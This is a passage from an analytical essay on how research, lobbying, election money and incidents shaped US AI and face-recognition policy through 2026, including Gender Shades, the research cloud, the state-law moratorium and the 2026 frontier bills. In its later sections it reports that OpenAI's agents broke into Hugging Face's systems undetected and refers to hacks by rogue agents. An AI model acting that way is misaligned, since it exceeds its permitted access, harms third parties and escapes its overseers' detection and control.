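Each product was right about 88% to 94% of the time, but most of the errors involved one group. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for about 61% of IBM's errors (0.213 × 34.7%, or 7.4 percentage points of an overall error rate of 12.1%).

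Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

This is unusually good evidence that research changed something. The three companies in the first study improved a lot in little over a year, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as those three had at the start. Amazon and Kairos might have been improving too, since the first study didn't test them, but they clearly had further to go.

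Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Police mostly use matching. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, tested 189 matching algorithms on some 18 million photographs. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. NIST also complained that people were citing studies of gender classification as if they were tests of face recognition.

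Some governments had acted before NIST reported. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Its supervisors wrote in the ordinance that the danger to civil rights outweighed the benefits. That objection would apply even to software that made no mistakes. More than a dozen cities followed.

California's legislature relied more on accuracy when it banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years from January 2020. It declared in its findings that the technology had been "repeatedly demonstrated to misidentify women, young people, and people of color". The finding cited no study, and *Gender Shades* did not test for age. Brendan Klare and colleagues had reported in 2012 that face recognition software was less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30, so their paper is closer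 to the finding. The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, also had a personal reason to worry. In an American Civil Liberties Union test in August 2019, Amazon's software had wrongly matched him and 25 other California legislators to police mug shots.

*Gender Shades* reached Congress more directly. The House Oversight Committee called Buolamwini as a witness in May 2019, and its Democratic chairman and senior Republican both said they wanted to act on face recognition. The limit that got furthest was a clause in the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act that would have kept the technology off federal officers' body cameras. The House passed the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. Talks there broke down largely over whether people could sue individual officers. In 2020, 2021 and 2023, Senator Ed Markey and others introduced a separate bill to stop federal agencies from using face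 recognition, but it never got out of committee.

Companies went further than Congress. In June 2020, during the protests over Floyd's murder, IBM left the market for general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. *Gender Shades* had already made the companies an obvious target. But they had ignored calls to stop selling the technology for two years, and gave way within three weeks of the killing.

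Some of the local limits did not last. California let its ban expire in 2023. In 2021 Virginia stopped local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, but in 2022 it began allowing them to use software that scored at least 98% in a NIST test. Once vendors had fixed the inaccuracy that researchers had measured, legislators could treat the problem as solved. The studies of bias had brought support to campaigners who thought the technology dangerous even when it worked, but could not help them defend a ban once the software improved.

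### The national research cloud

In 2019 the heads of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li (who later co-led the Californian report), proposed that the government give university researchers the computing power that only large companies could afford. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) describes their plan for a "National Research Cloud", which would offer affordable computing and datasets from bodies like Medicare. Etchemendy told Axios that people at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do AI research. This was a good example because every senator has such colleges in their state.

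Stanford HAI asked Congress for a task force of academics, officials and companies to plan the cloud before building it. A bill to create the task force soon had support from Amazon's cloud business, Google and Mozilla, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also backed the plan. Cloud companies could expect to sell the government some of the computing, and no industry stood to lose.

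Congress put the bill into the annual defence act, which passes even when other bills stall. Trump vetoed that act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The project appears in the law as the National AI Research Resource, so searching the law for Stanford's own phrase won't find it.

Stanford's influence on this step is easier to document than most, because the university disclosed it. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a blueprint for the task force, states that Stanford lobbied for the law and that Russell Wald, one of the blueprint's co-authors, built a coalition to support it. Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* adds that 22 leading computer science universities took part. A later Stanford HAI article on the student course that produced the blueprint quotes Wald, the institute's policy director, on "our success with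 this initiative being accepted by Congress". People who lobby for a law have a reason to claim credit for it, but nobody seems to dispute that Stanford made the proposal first, and Congress enacted roughly the step it had asked for.

After the task force published its interim findings, Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence* (2022) noted that a large majority of the task force's recommendations "aligned very closely with our white paper". These included tiered access to government data and reserving some resources for research on trustworthy AI. But Li was a member of the task force, so the blueprint's high adoption count has the same weakness as Project 2025's.

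In its final report in early 2023, the task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Congress did not provide the money, about $430 million a year. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden instead told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot within 90 days, and NSF (2024) announced the launch the following January. The pilot used existing budgets and donations from companies, including about $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft.

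Members of both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to make the resource permanent. Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* quotes one speaker thanking the institute's leaders for "their early work and vision". Such thanks are weak evidence on their own, because politicians tend to thank their hosts, but these are consistent with the rest of the record.

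Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and others reintroduced it in 2025. That year a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivalled the leading American ones at a lower cost. Witnesses at a House hearing on the model argued that the United States needed the research resource to compete, MeriTalk reported. Kingdon would have called this a policy window, and the proposed solution had been ready for five years. Congress still had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

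The bill was delayed even though hardly anyone opposed it. The full resource needed new money every year, whereas the task force had cost almost nothing and Congress could attach it to a bill that had to pass. The pilot may also have made the bill less urgent, because members could point to something that already existed. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept the pilot. In autumn 2025 the NSF offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the resource, a little over 1% of what the task force had requested for the whole project.

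### Adam Thierer's "learning period"

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. The paper proposed that Congress temporarily pause new AI regulation. The pause would block new federal licensing schemes and general-purpose AI regulators, and override state and local laws that got in the way of a national market. Legislators could use the time to find out which problems needed new rules, while existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, stayed in force.

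The model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. Thierer credited such restraint with helping the American internet industry grow. This single historical case is weak evidence, because the internet might have grown quickly anyway and a ban on taxes is much narrower than a ban on regulation. The paper's other main evidence was that legislators had proposed more than 700 AI measures, but most bills never pass, so that number is a poor guide to what companies would have to obey.

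Thierer kept recommending the pause to Congress, in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 (Thierer, 2024) and in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), a submission to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses at a hearing what they thought of a "learning period moratorium". Three days later the House committee published a clause for the year's main budget bill that would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

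Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, concludes that Cruz had taken R Street's language and that the two chambers had been coordinating. The phrase is unusual enough to make the first claim convincing. The House committee that wrote the clause had also received the proposal five weeks earlier. But Thierer told a reporter that he wrote none of the language (R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*).

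The House clause matched Thierer's proposal only in part. Thierer had suggested leaving areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement to the states, and had also wanted to restrain federal agencies. The clause made no exceptions for those areas and did nothing about federal agencies, though it spared state laws that treated AI like any other technology.

Companies wanted something similar. At the hearing where Cruz used the phrase, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be hard to comply with "50 different sets of regulation", according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Republicans might well have tried to override state laws without R Street, but Thierer probably gave them the idea of doing it through a temporary pause, which had a respectable precedent, at a time when Congress could not agree on federal rules to replace the states' rules.

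### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Republicans put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Under the Byrd rule, every provision of such a bill must mainly concern the budget. The drafters therefore attached the ban to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. The supposed connection was that state laws would hinder this work by slowing the spread of AI.

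Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that an attempt to remove the ban in committee failed. Thierer was one of four witnesses at a House hearing on the subject a week later, on 21 May, but the committee had already approved the text, so his testimony there can't have shaped it. The hearing record, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), includes protests from state attorneys general and legislators. It also includes a *Washington Post* article reporting that police in New Orleans had secretly monitored people with face recognition, which the city had limited. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but called the ban a "giveaway to the tech industry".

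The House passed the bill the next day by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the ban by then exempted state laws with criminal penalties. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) says Senate Republicans changed the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. A late compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

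The vote makes opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had failed, because it was no longer worth defending. The left-leaning Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, warned that it failed because of how it had been fitted to the budget rules, not because nearly every senator objected to overriding state laws. Thierer blamed Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" (R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*). These explanations are compatible. Reconciliation left the bill's managers needing almost every Republican vote, so a few Republicans who distrusted technology companies could stop it. The most prominent of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, said that the ban could let those companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal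 Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025). Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

R Street's research did little to answer Blackburn's objection, which was about who would protect children and musicians in the meantime. Thierer had argued that state laws would slow innovation and help China.

### The ban after the vote

Supporters of the ban did not give up, but after July 2025 they had trouble finding a bill to carry it.

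| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican leaders look for another bill, including the defence act | States could not enforce them | Left out of the defence act |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits against states, and loss of some broadband money | In force |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan | Overridden for three years | Drew criticism from a safety group |
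| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Open to public comment |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Weaker laws give way, stronger ones stand | Not yet law |

Republican lawmakers tried again in November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and an executive order from Trump followed (The Markup, 2025, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*). The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its threat to withhold broadband money resembles the one in the Senate's version of the ban, so at least one part of the failed clause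 survived.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, and a year later no court had ruled on the administration's theory. The order may still have had some effect. In May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. But the governor had had doubts about the original law since signing it in 2024, and legislators might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

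Obernolte said in February 2026 that the failed ban had been "very misunderstood" and that Congress still needed to go first in setting rules, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). His June draft with Trahan, who had attacked the ten-year ban, would have overridden state laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that critics thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The original internet tax ban also lasted three years, though this could be a coincidence, since three years is a common length for a temporary rule.

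The two sponsors' FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Californian report. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats had just won control of the House, so from January they would no longer need Republican votes to move a bill there. R Street's case for the pause had not changed since 2024, but the leading House bill now protected the laws that Thierer most wanted Congress to stop.

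## How much do lobbying and AI incidents decide?

People who doubt that research changes laws usually name money or events as the real causes. Several of the largest technology companies wanted something like Thierer's pause, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the break-in became public, House members introduced two bills on frontier models.

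### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The largest study of lobbying in the United States is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three other political scientists. To avoid studying only well-known disputes, they drew lobbyists at random from disclosure records and asked each one about the latest issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed for four years from 1999. For each issue, they grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", added up each side's lobbying money, donations and connections, and checked which side got its way.

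Lobbying resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years, despite millions of dollars of lobbying.

Money may matter a good deal even when spending doesn't predict which side wins. Rich companies and poor charities often join the same coalition, and there may be rich companies on both sides. If a phone company fights a cable company, their spending roughly cancels out and doesn't predict the winner, even though neither could have competed without it. Groups may also spend most when they expect to lose, which would hide any effect of spending.

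Baumgartner and colleagues point out that the policies that survived had often come from earlier lobbying. A side that likes the existing law wins if nothing changes, which is what usually happens. The sample of 98 issues also includes only those that somebody was paying a lobbyist to work on, so it leaves out problems that nobody could afford to raise.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of the public, the affluent and organised interest groups. The positions of business groups helped to predict whether a change was adopted, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Affluent and average Americans agree on most issues, so it is hard to separate their influence in the data, but this doesn't affect the result on business groups.

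Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 suggests how the findings can fit together. Kang estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a policy's chance of enactment, but that the average return on the money was over 130%. If a law would cost an industry $2 billion, for example, an $8.7 million campaign that lowers its chance of passing by one percentage point saves the industry an expected $20 million, a return of 130%. A one-point change is too small to detect in a sample of 98 issues, so lobbying can be a good investment even when spending is a poor predictor of whether a policy is enacted.

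For AI, the most useful result may be the 60% figure. The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so companies that want none are defending the status quo, which usually wins. A think tank that wants such a law needs an unusual outcome, while one that opposes it can easily take credit if no law passes, even though that was the likely result anyway.

### What AI companies do with their influence

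Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put some goals far above others.

When asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to think about some problems and not others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned "academic capture" through funding and ties to universities, and nine mentioned information management. Much of this influence passes through research, as when a company pays for a study and sends it to a committee, so money and research aren't entirely separate causes.

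Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts notice, but not how often those channels change a law. The experts may also have noticed public campaigns more than private phone calls.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is open to capture because officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people mostly work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It expects more trouble from the teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens and who could press a central regulator. Even if technology companies seldom seek protective rules, the experts' fear of weak rules could still be justified, since a company can oppose regulation without wanting protection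 from it. Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture by technical overload in public comments to agencies, but companies have better places to exert influence.

Companies can also lobby by drafting bills. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than before. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If nobody had leaked the draft, a clause from it could have entered a bill without any public sign of its origin, and text matching would have had no public source to compare it with.

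OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised in June for relying on private assessors that did not yet exist. The institute said government testing could be faster and more independent, since there were only about five leading laboratories. Of the federal bills of late 2026, two rely on independent verification organisations and one on government testers. Both ideas were older than either document, so the bills did not necessarily get them from OpenAI or the institute.

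### Election money

The AI laboratories' disclosed spending on lobbying was small until recently. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. In the 2026 elections, the industry's donors spent far more through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Two main networks spent money on the midterms. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of the money for Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes that network as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Public First backs candidates who want safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending through federal records. According to a summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's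 *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The amount spent on Bores was about twelve times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in all of 2024.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, after the RAISE Act had already become law. His loss doesn't show that money beat him, because the $21.3 million includes spending for him as well as against him, and the result of a single crowded primary has too many other possible explanations. The warning to other legislators may matter more than who won the seat, though Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

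*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and that the super PACs also lost their largest bet on a general election race, in South Carolina. Republicans lost the House in the same election, so these candidates might have lost anyway. By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the money had little chance to affect those results.

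AI now has donors on both sides, like many of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. The money may matter most for what candidates avoid saying, which counts of wins and losses don't include.

### Dating the bills against the incidents

An incident can affect a law by giving legislators a new idea or by drawing attention to an old one. Dates can often rule out the first by showing that the idea was proposed before the incident.

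| 2026 | Incident or warning | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability | |
| 4 June | | Draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 12 June | Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models | |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, dated 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
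| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| 23 July | | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced |
| September | Current and former AI company employees warn of existential risk | Senators seek a vote on a 2025 bill |
| 19 November | | SAFE AI Act outline; revised FRONTIER Act |
| Early December | | SAFE AI Act draft; MONITOR Act introduced |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, lists the break-in as one of two incidents the bill is meant to address. But the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in publicly, as Virtualization &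 Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out.

The sponsors are very unlikely to have heard about the attack privately, although it had begun on 9 July. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that even OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after 16 July. In process-tracing terms, the claim that the break-in inspired the bill fails a hoop test.

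The other incident in Lieu's announcement is more likely to have influenced the bill. According to the announcement, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June to stop two Anthropic models, and the bill would give the government a power designed for that purpose. The dates fit, and the episode exposed a particular gap in the law. It may have persuaded the sponsors that the government needed such a power, but the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had put emergency powers over dangerous AI into a model bill two years earlier, in April 2024. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability.

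The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day as Lieu's bill, had even less to do with the Hugging Face break-in. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. That draft collected older bills, including one to write the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors then revised it over seven weeks of feedback and narrowed its override of state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The break-in was public for only the last of those weeks.

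The announcement of Mythos in April is harder to rule out as an influence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in Washington to that announcement, after months in which the White House had dismissed national security concerns about AI. The Great American draft came two months later, so Mythos could have affected its timing and perhaps its contents. But Obernolte had been calling for federal rules since at least February.

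### Where the provisions came from

By December there were three main federal proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government standards and hold developers liable for unintended actions against other people.

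Almost every main provision had been proposed earlier in some form. Approval before release resembles the licensing that Sam Altman asked Congress for in 2023 and that *Frontier AI Regulation* raised as a possibility two months later. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep advanced systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). California's bills had included safety frameworks and incident reports since 2024.

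The idea of independent verification goes back further. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggested a voluntary version in 2025, in which certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act when it came out, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The idea could plausibly have passed from the papers to an advocacy group and then into the bill, but the public record does not show who brought it to the sponsors.

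The most novel clause, in the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. But Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had written in May 2023 that companies could agree to limit the yearly growth in capability at the frontier. A legislator turned the idea into a draft law only after a year of incidents had made it seem less strange.

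An earlier AI proposal for stationing evaluators inside companies is harder to identify. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, September 2026) called independent monitors within AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" but did not name who had made it. Drafters also had a model outside AI, since American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s. This provision may really be a response to companies' failure that summer to notice what their own agents were doing.

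### What the incidents did change

The incidents and warnings mostly drew attention to proposals that already existed, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the employees' warnings in September had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals". Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill and wrote that hacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Lieu said in August that further hacks made his bill more urgent.

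A crisis can persuade dozens of members of Congress but still not lead to a vote if it doesn't persuade the few people who control the schedule. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

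Five months is also a short time. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. If the AI bills follow a similar path, they would pass around the end of 2027. But many disasters lead to no law at all, so this one case is weak evidence of how likely the AI bills are to pass.

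The proposals did become stronger during 2026. The June draft would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the December bills does, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The incidents may have helped, but so may the Democrats' win in the House. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, also had a local reason to support it. In a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy welcomed the room the act left for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

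The executive branch moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 only 15 months before. As with the chip controls, an idea that had stalled in a legislature advanced through the executive branch, which didn't need a vote.

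### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 called for rules based on evidence, but researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof leads lawmakers to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Harms that are diffuse or new are also harder to study than harms that are easy to measure or have already happened. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper therefore argues that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and it lists 15 goals for doing so. In its view, rules about process, such as registration and documentation, need less proof than limits on what companies may build.

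Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including all three leaders of the Californian working group, make the other case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want scientific understanding to guide policy and worry about laws that respond to hype. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and protection for outside researchers.

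Each side concedes a good deal to the other. Casper and colleagues call evidence irreplaceable in policymaking. Bommasani and colleagues accept that politics, interests and institutions also shape policy. They also ask for laws that generate evidence, which means accepting that some laws must come before the evidence. Casper and Bommasani worked together on the *International AI Safety Report*. In practice, both would support much of SB 53.

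People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy disagree more than the two articles do, because some of them use the phrase to oppose regulation. Casper and colleagues cite a post titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped to fund Leading the Future. A legislator who hears a call for more evidence has to ask which rules the caller would support in the meantime.

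People still disagree about how to treat a danger that has not happened yet. One sensible answer is to demand more proof for costlier rules. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 billion and a rule would certainly prevent it. If the rule costs $50 million, it is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. If it costs $2 billion, the chance must be above 20%. An incident reporting rule could meet the lower threshold on fairly thin evidence, while a limit on how fast capabilities grow might have to meet one closer to the higher. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance, and people who expect a far worse disaster will support a rule even if they think the chance is far lower.

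The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), describes its testing programme as a way to give Congress empirical data for future oversight, but it would also keep untested systems off the market. Someone who accepts the case for gathering evidence could reasonably support the testing and reject the ban on selling untested systems.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the worry about who holds the evidence. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it five days before OpenAI said its models were involved. On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, and the next day OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more. In a 31 July letter, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. A reporting law would have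 forced OpenAI to tell the government what it knew, but could not have made it detect the attack sooner.
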